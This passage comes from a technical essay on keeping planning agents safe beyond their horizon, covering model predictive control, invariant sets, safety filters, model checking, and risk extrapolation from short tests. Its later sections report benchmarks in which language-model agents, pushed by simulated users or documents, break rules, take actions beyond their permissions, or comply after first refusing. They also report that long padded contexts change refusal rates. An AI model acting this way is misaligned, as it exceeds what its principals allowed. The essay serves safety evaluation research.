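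As speed increases, the car's stopping distance grows faster than the planning window it needs. At 20 m/s the car needs a window of 4.5 s instead of 2.5 s, but its stopping distance rises from 10 m to 40 m. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) applies the same reasoning to a passenger car and adds a rule that the car starts braking if the planner hasn't found a new plan by the end of the interval.

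### What a longer window rules out

The same idea works for any system with a correct model. Let X be the set of permitted states, and let S_N be the set of states from which some N-step plan stays in X throughout. A state belongs to S_N if it is permitted and some action leads to a state with a safe plan for the remaining N − 1 steps:

$$S_0 = X, \qquad S_N = \{x \in X : f(x,u) \in S_{N-1} \text{ for some action } u\}$$

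where f(x, u) is the next state. Dropping the last step of a safe plan leaves a shorter safe plan, so every state in S_{N+1} is also in S_N. The sets can only shrink as the window grows.

For the car at 10 m/s, with half-second steps, S₁ contains every distance to the wall of at least 4.4 m, S₂ every distance of at least 7.5 m, S₃ at least 9.4 m, and S₄ at least 10 m. After that the set stops shrinking, because the car can stop within 10 m.

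The four-step planner accepts exactly the right states but can still crash, as the 14.5 m example shows. It requires only that its first step lead to a state in S₃, which includes some states from which the car can't stop. The planner stays safe once S_{N−1} and S_N are the same set, because every acceptable first step then leads to a state it will also accept. For the car this happens at five steps, or 2.5 s, which matches the rule of Kousik and colleagues.

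If there are only m permitted states, the sets can shrink at most m times, so a window of m + 1 steps is always enough. With infinitely many states, there may be no sufficient window. An example is the doubling system from the discussion of replanning costs, in which the next state is 2x + u, with the push u limited to between −1 and 1 and the state to between −10 and 10. At x = 1, a full push of u = −1 holds the state in place. From any higher state, the excess over 1 doubles at every step even with a full push. The N-step planner accepts every state up to 1 + 9/2ᴺ, so however long its window is, it accepts some states from which the system must eventually exceed 10.

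A set is control-invariant if from each of its states some action keeps the system inside the set. Every control-invariant set of permitted states lies within every S_N, because an agent that can stay safe forever can stay safe for N steps. The states that belong to every S_N form the largest such set if either there are finitely many actions, or X is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and f is continuous. In the second case, each state that belongs to every S_N has, for each N, an action that begins a safe N-step plan. A subsequence of these actions converges, and the limit action leads to a state that also has safe plans of every length.

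Without such a condition, a state can have safe plans of every finite length but no safe endless plan. Suppose a driver at a junction must choose among infinitely many one-way roads, and road n ends at a cliff after n kilometres. For any distance, the driver can choose a road that is safe for that long, but every road eventually reaches a cliff.

### Making every plan end somewhere safe

To keep the agent safe after the window ends, engineers usually require every plan to reach a terminal set by its last step. If that set is control-invariant, the planner is recursively feasible, meaning that if it has an admissible plan now, it will have one at every later step.

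Fink gives the standard proof. Suppose the current plan takes the actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} through the states x₁, …, x_N, and x_N is in the terminal set. The agent carries out u₀ and arrives at x₁, as predicted. It can reuse the rest of the old plan, u₁, …, u_{N−1}, to reach x_N. Because the terminal set is control-invariant, some action from x_N keeps the agent inside it. Adding that action gives a new N-step plan that respects every limit and ends in the terminal set. The same argument applies at every later step.

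This shifted plan must be available, but the agent doesn't have to follow it. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025) recommends using the plan as the solver's starting guess, so that the solver needs fewer iterations.

The proof doesn't use the cost function, so the guarantee holds whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, where a language model turns a user's command into a cost function for a robot. If the language model makes a mistake, the robot may do the wrong task, but it should still avoid the states the designer has ruled out.

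Fink demonstrates the difference with a moving mass whose position and speed must both stay between −10 and 10. The mass starts at position 7.3 with a speed of 10 and needs ten steps to stop. The starting position is presumably rounded from 7.25, the last point from which the mass can stop in time. With a five-step window and no terminal set, the planner finds a plan five times in a row and then finds none. With the terminal set, the planner brakes fully from the start, and the mass stops in time.

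With a terminal set, the set of acceptable starting states grows with the window instead of shrinking, because any plan that ends in the terminal set can be extended by one step inside it. The table shows both effects in the doubling system, where the true limit is 1. The second column uses the single state 0 as the terminal set.

| Window | Largest starting state accepted if plans must end at 0 | Largest starting state accepted with no terminal set |
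|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 2.125 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 1.281 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.009 |

When the window is short, a planner with the terminal set rejects states from which it could have kept the agent safe, while a planner without it accepts states from which the agent can no longer avoid becoming unsafe.

A small terminal set also restricts what the agent does. If every plan for the car must end at a standstill, a planner with a 2 s window can't hold a speed above 7.5 m/s, even on an empty road, because it must be able to cruise for half a second and then stop within the remaining 1.5 s. The limit drops to 2.5 m/s with a 1 s window, while a 2.5 s window lets the car drive at its top speed of 10 m/s.

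At the other extreme, the terminal set can be the largest control-invariant set, which here contains every state from which the car can still stop before the wall. Fink notes that the acceptable starting states are then the same for every window. Even a planner that looks only half a second ahead is safe, though at 12 m from the wall it has to brake immediately at 2.85 m/s² or more.

### What holds without a terminal set

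A suitable terminal set can be hard to find, and one that is too small makes the planner overcautious. The alternatives rely on either a long window or the cost function.

A long enough window often keeps the agent safe afterwards, as it does for the car. But Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* that one generally can't know how long the window must be, and that it may be too long for the agent to compute a plan in time.

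The cost function can help keep the agent safe by moving it steadily towards a safe target. When the inequality behind the performance bound for replanning holds, the planned cost falls at every step. Suppose it holds for every state whose planned cost is at most β. These states form a sublevel set, and an agent that starts in this set never leaves it. A state without an admissible plan counts as having infinite cost, so it lies outside the set and the agent never reaches it.

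In the doubling system with limited pushes, the three-step planner halves the state at each step as long as the state is at most 2/3. Above that, it can't push hard enough to halve the state. Its planned cost for states up to 2/3 is 4x², so the sublevel set with β = 16/9 is safe. This guarantee is cautious, because the planner in fact succeeds from every starting state below 1. The one-step planner fails from every starting state except 0. It never pushes while its next state is within the limits, so the state doubles until no allowed push can keep it within them.

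*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the certified region. It divides the window into N ordinary steps and a tail of M steps, and multiplies the costs in the tail by a weight λ. The inequality has to hold only in a small region Ω around the target, where the M-step cost is at most β. The weight must be at least 1/α, where α is the fraction in that inequality.

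The proof has to show that plans reach Ω although nothing forces them to. If an optimal plan is outside Ω after N steps, it must have been outside at every earlier step too, since staying in Ω once inside would have had a lower cost. Each step outside adds at least some amount d to the plan's cost, and the tail then adds more than λβ, so the total exceeds Nd + λβ. From any starting state with a planned cost of at most this amount, the plan must therefore reach Ω, which then serves as a terminal set.

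Raising the weight λ enlarges the certified region. In the doubling system with N = 2 and M = 3, Ω reaches up to 0.667. The certified region reaches 0.77 at λ = 1.08, the smallest permitted value, and 0.90 at λ = 10. As λ grows further, the region's upper limit approaches 0.917, the highest state from which two full pushes can bring the system into Ω.

The scheme requires the planner to compute N + M steps, and it guarantees only that the total cost is at most λ times the lowest possible. In Perez and colleagues' example, which has two state variables, the weights go up to 10,000. At that level the bound puts almost no limit on how poor the performance could be, though the actual loss may be small.

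Perez and colleagues also review earlier results, one of which removes the need for any such region around the target but typically requires very large windows.

### When the invariant set is too hard to compute

For the car, the largest control-invariant set follows from the formula for stopping distance. For most robots, nobody can write the set down as a formula, and the computation grows quickly with the number of variables. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) describes a related calculation of all the places a small rover could reach while following a given plan. This seven-dimensional calculation used 504 GB of memory. A more precise version didn't fit into 3.5 TB, and greater precision was possible only after splitting the model into two smaller parts.

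Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes the largest control-invariant set from a safety value. For each state, this value is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it keeps that margin as large as it can. The set contains every state with a value of zero or more. For the car, the safety value is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. It is 12 − 10 = 2 m at the start and 7 − 10 = −3 m after half a second of cruising.

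Wang and colleagues require every plan to end in a state with a non-negative safety value. They tested this on a simulated car that had two seconds to reach a goal among obstacles, with time steps of 0.01 s.

| Window in steps | Successful runs without the terminal constraint | Successful runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 100% |
| 20 | 90% | 100% |
| 40 | 98% | 99% |

A longer window prevented most of the accidents when the planner had no constraint. Once the constraint was added, window length had little effect on safety, though longer windows still gave routes that scored better on the planning objective. The constraint made the car slightly more cautious. With a 20-step window, its route scored better than the unconstrained planner's in only 46% of trials. Wang and colleagues don't explain the single failure at 40 steps. The guarantee assumes an exact safety value, but they computed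 an approximate one on a grid.

A grid is impractical for a robot arm with twelve state variables, so a trained neural network estimated the safety value instead. The arm succeeded in 11 of 15 trials with the constraint and 3 of 15 without it, but the learned value does not formally guarantee safety.

An approximation can lie entirely inside the true invariant set and still be unsafe to use as a terminal set. Suppose an approximation for the car wrongly leaves out all states between 3 m and 5 m from the wall. A car at 10 m/s and 12 m away can stop 2 m short of the wall, but it must leave the approximate set for about half a second on the way. A planner required to stay in the set would find no plan at the edge of this gap.

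Lunardi and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition. They call a set N-step control-invariant if the agent can always either stay in it or return to it within N steps. If the last plan reached the set r steps ahead, the new plan must reach it r − 1 steps ahead. Whenever a new plan also reaches the set at a later step, the planner moves the requirement to that step. If the required step becomes the current one, the robot abandons its task and follows an emergency path to a standstill.

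The test used a simulated three-joint arm with a target close to the limit of one joint. Each planner had 100 runs. The safety margin is the percentage reduction in the joint speeds that a neural network had judged safe.

| Planner | Failures with a 2% margin | Failures with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 31 | 31 |
| Penalty for ending outside the set | 31 | 31 |
| The same penalty, with emergency stop | 19 | 8 |
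| Strict terminal set, with emergency stop | 22 | 9 |
| Moving requirement, with emergency stop | 5 | 3 |

The penalty alone prevented no failures, because the planner could incur it and continue towards the joint limit. The results for the moving requirement assume that the emergency path is ready within one 5 ms step, but computing it on the hardware took up to 80 ms.

*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) solves many versions of the problem at once, each requiring the arm to be in the set at a different step. The planner then uses the solution that is in the set furthest ahead. In 500 runs per setting, the failure rate fell from 13.4% with a 2% margin to 1.8% with a 15% margin. Much of this drop came from the emergency stop, which failed 91% of the time with the small margin and 37% with the large one. The parallel version completed more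 tasks than the moving requirement at every margin, which is its main benefit so far, but it failed slightly more often at the two smaller margins.

### Overriding an unsafe planner

A safety filter leaves the planner as it is and checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the action would take the agent out of the invariant set, the filter substitutes the closest action that keeps the agent inside it. This works with any planner, including a neural network that nobody understands. For the car at 12 m, the filter would replace cruising with braking at 2.85 m/s² for half a second. After that the car has no margin left and must brake fully until it stops.

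This example also shows what Wang and colleagues mean when they call safety filters "inherently myopic". The filter intervenes at the last moment, and the planner doesn't account for the intervention when it plans. A planner with a terminal set accounts for the restriction in advance and can slow down gently.

Control barrier functions make the intervention more gradual by limiting how fast the agent may use up its margin. For example, one could require the car to lose no more margin per second than it has left. At 10 m/s with a 2 m margin, it would have to brake immediately at 4 m/s² or more.

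Another method, model predictive shielding, uses a backup policy such as full braking. Before each action, the agent simulates the backup policy from the state the action leads to. It carries out the action only if the backup policy would bring it safely to a small invariant set such as a standstill. This avoids computing a large invariant set in advance, but Lunardi and colleagues consider a good backup policy about as hard to find as such a set.

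*Safe-by-Design* (Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis, 2025) combines a barrier function with an estimate of future cost and shrinks the planning window to an instant. If the barrier function and the cost estimate meet certain conditions, the planner always has an admissible action, stays within the limits and reaches its target.

In a simulation of turning a satellite similar to the Hubble telescope, a conventional planner that looked 200 to 400 s ahead took about 1 s on average to compute each action, but the controller had to act every 0.1 s. The instantaneous planner took 0.003 ms and performed slightly better on the control objective. In a second test, the telescope started from 100 different positions and never pointed into a forbidden cone.

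An agent that looks almost no distance ahead can thus be as safe as one that looks minutes ahead, if someone has done the longer-range computation beforehand. That computation took 72 s for the first test and over four minutes for the second. Its result is valid for only one target position, and someone has to choose the form of both functions. The simulated satellite also behaved exactly as the planner's model predicted.

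### Disturbances and errors in the model

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the agent arrives exactly where it expected. Fink's moving mass starts at the edge of the safe region, so any push in the wrong direction leaves it without a feasible plan. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop. If the planner allowed only 10 m, the car may hit the wall at 4.5 m/s.

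The guarantee still holds if the disturbances have a known maximum size and the planner allows for the worst case. Suppose each step of the doubling system also adds an unknown disturbance of up to 0.2 in either direction. A full push can now hold the state only up to 0.8, because 2 × 0.8 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.8. In general, a disturbance of up to W lowers this limit from 1 to 1 − W, and no push can hold the system if W is more than 1.

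To use this in a planner, engineers tighten the constraints. In the tube method that Schwenkel and colleagues use, a correction pulls the real state back towards the planned one. In the doubling system, a correction of −2 times the gap between the two states cancels the old gap, so the gap never exceeds the latest disturbance of 0.2. The correction can use up to 0.4 of the available push, which leaves 0.6 for the plan. The planned state must then stay within 0.6 of zero, which keeps the real state within 0.8.

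Benders and colleagues use the same principle for mobile robots. They keep the planned path further from obstacles than the real robot has to be, so the robot is safe as long as its tracking error stays within a known limit. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* also enlarges every obstacle by the largest possible error in the robot's estimate of its own position, and treats areas the sensors can't see as obstacles.

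The planner can allow for errors in its model in a similar way. Kousik and colleagues plan with a simple model in which a car can change its speed and its rate of turning instantly. They bound the difference between this model and a more realistic one, and then compute every place the realistic car could reach while following a given plan. The planner rejects the plan if any of those places contains an obstacle. The guarantee is reliable only if the bound is, and engineers have to obtain the bound from an even better model or from measurements.

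Moving obstacles can invalidate the old plan even if the robot behaves perfectly. If a pedestrian steps onto the planned path, the shifted plan is no longer admissible, and the planner may not find another. Benders and colleagues note that any proof then needs an assumption about the obstacles, for example that they will avoid the robot or stay within known areas. They also warn against continuing the old plan when the planner fails, because that ignores whatever has changed. They would instead stop the robot and find out what went wrong.

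If disturbances have no upper limit, no amount of tightening is enough. Even if normally distributed noise is usually small, it will eventually push the doubling system past 1, and no action can then bring it back. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) states that a controller facing unbounded disturbances generally can't guarantee both recursive feasibility and respect for the limits at every step. Its controller instead limits a discounted sum of violation probabilities, and adjusts this limit over time so that an admissible plan always exists. Recursive feasibility is then a weaker guarantee, because an admissible plan may include some risk of a violation. Discounting also gives little weight to violations far in the future.

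## What does a safety test over a short period say about a longer one?

Terminal sets and safety filters change how an agent acts. A tester usually can't change the agent, and has to judge from watching it for a limited time whether it would stay safe for longer.

If the tester has a complete model of the agent and its surroundings, a finite check can sometimes establish whether the agent will stay safe indefinitely. If accidents happen by chance, the tester also needs an assumption about how the risk changes during the run.

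### Checking every run of k steps

Bounded model checking finds errors in circuits and programs. The engineer supplies a complete model and a description of the bad states, and a solver searches for any run of up to k steps that reaches one of them. The search covers every run up to that length, which ordinary testing rarely does. But *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* points out that the basic method can't prove that there are no errors.

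A counter starts at 0, adds 1 at each step, and goes back to 0 after 255. If the machine it controls fails when the counter reaches 200, only a check of at least 200 steps will find the failure. A check of 255 steps would find a failure at any value, because by then the counter has taken every value it can.

The completeness threshold is the number of steps a check must cover for a clean result to hold over any longer period. For the requirement that a system never enters a bad state, *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) equates this threshold with the system's diameter. The diameter is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the shortest route.

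The threshold can be very long even for a simple system. If a machine fails when its binary counter returns to 0, each extra digit in the counter doubles the threshold. A 32-digit counter that advances every millisecond takes 49.7 days to return to 0, so a month-long test would not detect the failure.

Finding the threshold can also be as hard as the original problem. According to *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024), existing methods essentially have to compute every reachable state. Engineers can use the length of the longest path that never repeats a state as an upper limit, but this may be far too high. If a register with 256 possible values can jump from any value to any other, its diameter is 1, while the longest path without a repeat has 255 steps. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) notes that computing the longest such path is NP-hard,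 so no known method does it efficiently in general.

In some systems the threshold is small. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports diameters of 1 to 8 for published algorithms that let computers coordinate in synchronised rounds even if some of the computers fail. For these algorithms, a check of eight steps covers runs of any length.

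### Proving the next step from the last k

k-induction can prove that a system is safe without finding its threshold. It has two parts:

1. Every state that the system can reach within k − 1 steps is safe.
2. Whenever k states in a row are safe, the next state is safe too.

If both hold, the first k states are safe, so the next one is, and so on for ever.

Suppose a counter can hold the values 0 to 7 but in normal operation counts from 0 to 4 and returns to 0. The engineer wants to prove that it never reaches 7. The circuit would take it from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7, but it never reaches 5 in normal operation. With k = 1 the second part fails, because 6 is safe and leads to 7. With k = 2 it fails because 5 and 6 are both safe and lead in turn to 7. With k = 3 it succeeds, because no value leads to 5, so three safe values in a row can't come before 7. This proves that the counter never reaches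 7, however long it runs, although the engineer has checked only the first three states of the real run.

The counter that fails at 200 shows why the second part is necessary. The first part holds for every k up to 200. But a run of safe values ending in 199, however long, is followed by 200, so the second part fails for every k and the method never wrongly declares the counter safe.

The basic method would fail if the first counter could also pause at any value. The counter could then stay at 5 for any number of steps before going on to 6 and 7, so the second part would fail for every k. The fix is to consider only paths that never repeat a state. This is enough because a shortest path to a bad state has no repeats. *Formalizing the Soundness of the Encoding Methods of SAT-based Model Checking* (2020) proves that this version is sound.

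k-induction can't prove anything that ordinary induction, with k = 1, couldn't prove from a stronger statement. *Interpolating Strong Induction* (2019) shows that such a statement always exists. Here it is "the value is at most 4", which remains true from each step to the next. The set of states it describes plays the same part as a control-invariant set, except that the agent's behaviour is already fixed. For a real system the stronger statement is often much more complicated, so *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) describes k-induction as a trade-off in which a harder check allows a simpler statement.

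These methods are difficult to apply to an agent built on a language model. Its next action depends on the text of everything it has done so far, and that text grows with every step, so the agent rarely returns to an earlier state. Nobody has a complete model of a website or a customer either, so a tester can only sample the possible runs.

### A small risk at every step

Suppose an agent has a 0.001 chance of causing an accident at each step, whatever has happened before. The chance of getting through n steps without one is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000, and 0.005% for 10,000. To have a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 steps, the agent would need a risk of about 1 in 95,000 per step.

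Suppose a tester watches 300 runs of 100 steps each and sees no accidents. If the risk per run is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.99%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the risk is at most about 1% per run. If one of the 300 runs had ended in an accident, the limit would be about 1.6%.

This conclusion assumes that the test runs are independent of one another, that they resemble the runs the agent will face in use, and that the agent doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. To draw any conclusion about runs of 1,000 steps, the tester also has to make an assumption about the risk after step 100, because none of the test runs went past that step.

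| Assumed risk per step as the run goes on | Limit for 100 steps | Limit for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with the square root of the step number | 0.99% | 3.3% |
| Stays the same | 0.99% | 9.5% |
| Rises in proportion to the step number | 0.99% | 63% |

All three rows fit the 300 clean runs equally well. So does an agent that works like the counter and fails at step 200 of every run.

The tester could have spent the same 30,000 steps on 30 runs of 1,000 steps. If all 30 are clean, the limit for a run of 1,000 steps is again 9.5%, but the tester doesn't have to assume anything about how the risk changes. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs of 1,000 steps.

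Extrapolation can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. Suppose one workplace in ten carries a 1% risk of an accident per step and the others carry none. Over 100 steps, 6.3% of runs end in an accident. From that result, a tester who assumes the same constant risk everywhere would forecast 48% for runs of 1,000 steps. The true figure is 10%, because nearly every run in the risky workplaces has ended in an accident by then and the other workplaces are safe.

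### The safest choice depends on the length of the run

A machine has a 0.2% risk of an accident at each step. Its controller can order a repair. The repair takes one step and carries a 5% risk, but lowers the risk to 0.1% per step afterward.

| Length of run | Risk of an accident without the repair | Risk with the repair at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
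| 100 | 18.1% | 14.0% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 65.0% |

The controller that never repairs the machine looks safer in a ten-step test but more dangerous in a 100-step test. A receding-horizon planner that minimises the risk over its next 50 steps never orders the repair, however long the machine runs. The same planner with a 51-step window orders the repair immediately.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) study the general form of this problem in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*. They point out that the best strategy can depend heavily on the horizon, so they compare strategies using the overtaking criterion. They apply it to the probability of having reached the bad state instead of the accumulated reward. Under this criterion, ordering the repair at once is better than never ordering it.

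Overtaking can favour a strategy that few people would call safer. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two streams of probabilities of reaching a target. If the target is instead an accident, the first option carries an 11% risk at every step, while the second carries a 50% risk at the first step and 10% at each later one. The second option overtakes the first, but only at step 53, when the agent has a 0.2% chance of still being safe under either option. The accident happens after an average of 9.1 steps under the first option and 6 under the second.

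Sometimes every strategy is overtaken by another. In one example, an agent normally has a 1/2 chance of an accident at each step. It can take one step with no risk, but the next step then carries a 3/4 chance of an accident. Its chance of staying safe over both steps is 1/4, the same as for two normal steps. The safe step therefore helps only if it is the last one before the horizon.

An agent that knows the end date should save the safe step for the end. If it doesn't know the end date, it can pick a random date for the safe step, so that the step has some chance of coming last at every horizon. But it can always shift some probability from an early date to all later ones, which makes it safer at every later horizon. So no strategy is best, as in Gale's cake problem.

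Such cases depend on exact ties between probabilities. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that these cases disappear, at least among stationary strategies, if the transition probabilities are drawn at random and every transition is possible. One stationary strategy that doesn't randomise then overtakes all other stationary strategies from every starting state. It is still unknown whether a strategy that changes over time could overtake it.

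The proof uses eigenvalues. It takes the table of transition probabilities under a stationary strategy and deletes the row and column for the bad state. Multiplying repeatedly by this smaller table gives the probability that the agent is still safe after each number of steps. In the long run, each step multiplies that probability by the same factor λ, which is the smaller table's largest eigenvalue and the full table's second-largest, after 1. The strategy with the highest λ is the safest at long horizons. In the repair example, λ is 0.999 with the repair and 0.998 without it.

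### When the risk settles down

The eigenvalue also shows when a tester can reasonably extrapolate. Suppose an agent is in either a normal or a confused state, with these chances at each step:

| Present state | Next state normal | Next state confused | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Confused | 10% | 88% | 2% |

An agent that starts in the normal state has a 0.1% risk at its first step. The risk then rises because the agent is sometimes confused at later steps, although the table never changes. Here λ is 0.9975, so the risk per step approaches 0.25%.

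| Length of test | Accidents in the test | Forecast for a run ten times as long, at constant risk | True risk of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 10 steps | 1.6% | 15% | 21% |
| 100 steps | 21% | 91% | 92% |

The forecast from 100 steps is good because the risk has nearly stopped changing by then. Forecasts from shorter tests are too low because the agent is confused less often early in a run than it is later. A tester who starts every run with a fresh agent and stops early will miss this kind of risk, even with a very large number of runs.

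How long the risk takes to settle depends on how quickly the agent moves between states. If the agent became confused once in 10,000 steps and then stayed confused, a test of 100 steps would reveal almost none of the later risk. So the tester needs some idea of how long the slowest relevant change takes, such as a memory filling up or a permission expiring.

### Unsafe actions by language-model agents over more turns

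Researchers have started to test whether language-model agents become less safe as their work goes on. They measure length in several ways. One is the number of turns, where a turn is one message to the agent and its response, which may include an action such as sending a file. Another is context length, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's input. A third is task length, which is usually the time a person would need for the task.

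None of these is a planning window. An agent can take 1,000 turns while planning only one action ahead, or plan a year's work in its first turn.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 180 scenarios once with a limit of four turns and once with a limit of ten, keeping the model and instructions the same. The agents used simulated tools in settings such as a permit office or a hospital, while a simulated user pressed them to go further than their instructions allowed. The five models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 also judged whether the agent had acted unsafely at any point.

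| Kind of risk | Scenarios | Unsafe with up to 4 turns | Unsafe with up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that build up over many steps | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 28 (80.0%) |
| Gradual drift away from the original goal | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 22 (62.9%) |
| Fourteen other kinds | 110 | 34 (30.9%) | 39 (35.5%) |
| All | 180 | 78 (43.3%) | 89 (49.4%) |

The overall rise is small but unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.035). That p-value implies that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and 6 went from unsafe to safe. More turns can't undo an unsafe action, so those 6 must come from differences between the two runs or between the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with individual human reviewers 78% of the time, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other.

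If the risk per turn had stayed constant, 43.3% after four turns would have become 76% after ten. The actual figure was 49.4%, so most agents that were going to fail probably did so early. Jia and colleagues separately analyzed 170 unsafe episodes and found that in 93, the first unsafe step came within the first two turns. The ten-turn figure may also be lower partly because some conversations ended before the tenth turn.

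The drift result is surprising, since one would expect a goal to drift further in a longer conversation. But with only 35 scenarios, the test could easily have missed a rise of several percentage points. The researchers also included extra scenarios for the first two kinds of risk because they expected these to depend on length, so the overall rates don't reflect a typical mix of tasks.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in longer conversations, averaging 14.7 turns. The benchmark has 35 scenarios in seven areas of work. In each scenario, a simulated user, or sometimes a document the agent reads, leads the agent toward breaking a rule. The researchers judge the whole run, including which actions the agent carried out and whether it still had permission for them at the time. The table gives the percentage of runs with an unsafe outcome for six of the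 models.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

The order of the models hardly changes with length, so a short test would have ranked them well, but it would have underestimated the risk. Across all 13 models, the rate at four turns is about half the rate at full length, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it is a quarter. Here too, though, the risk grows more slowly than a constant risk per turn would imply. At a constant risk, Mistral Large 3's rate would rise from 35% at four turns to 58% at eight, but it rises only to 47%.

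Asif and colleagues also looked at 16 unsafe runs in detail. None of them failed in the first four turns, and half had failed by turn 11. These runs can't be typical of the whole benchmark, since the table shows many failures in the first four turns. They do show that an agent can act safely for ten turns and then fail.

GPT-4o's rate of unsafe outcomes was 22% when the simulated user could see and respond to the agent's behaviour, and 11% when the user couldn't. The risk at a given turn therefore depends on what has happened before, which matters when extrapolating from a short test to a longer period. Some agents also refused a request at first and went along with it later.

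The researchers also ran each case more than once. GPT-4o failed in 23% of cases when they ran each case once, and failed at least once in 42% of cases when they ran each five times. If every run had carried the same independent risk, the second figure would have been 73%, so some cases are evidently much more dangerous than others. Clean results from 300 runs of ten scenarios are therefore weaker evidence about new situations than clean results from 300 different scenarios run once each.

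### Refusals in a longer context

A longer run also gives the model more text to read, and this can change its behaviour even if nothing relevant has happened. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave agents harmful and harmless tasks from an existing benchmark, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

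With random padding after a harmful task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the paper's summary, but only to half the original rate according to the main text. GPT-5's rate stayed nearly the same at every length the researchers tried. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at moderate lengths, then more often near the limit of what it can read.

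A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a model has become more careful. GPT-4.1-nano's score on the harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that has lost track of its task may refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, and a model that stops refusing may still be unable to do the harmful task. Hadeliya and colleagues therefore question the refusal rate as a measure of safety. They also used the easiest version of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions, so the models could do worse on harder tasks.

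These models are no longer the strongest available, and the percentages may not carry over to newer ones. But the experiment shows that a refusal rate measured with a short prompt can overstate or understate how often the same model refuses at the end of a long run.

### How long the tasks have become

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

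By May 2026 METR's tasks were too short for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year. Agents do less well where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

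Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that increasing the length of task a model can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A 50% success rate is also far from the reliability that safety requires. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to use an agent's 50% horizon to estimate the length of task it can complete at higher success rates. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then succeed on 99% of 35-minute tasks and 99.9% of tasks lasting three and a half minutes.

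Ord's later paper *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that the failure rate probably falls as a task continues. If so, agents complete very long tasks more often than the simple model predicts, but short ones less often. For example, if the failure rate falls with the square root of the time, the same agent completes 11% of 400-hour tasks instead of 0.1%, but reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 30 seconds.

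Differences between tasks are one likely reason for the decline, as with the dangerous workplaces. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

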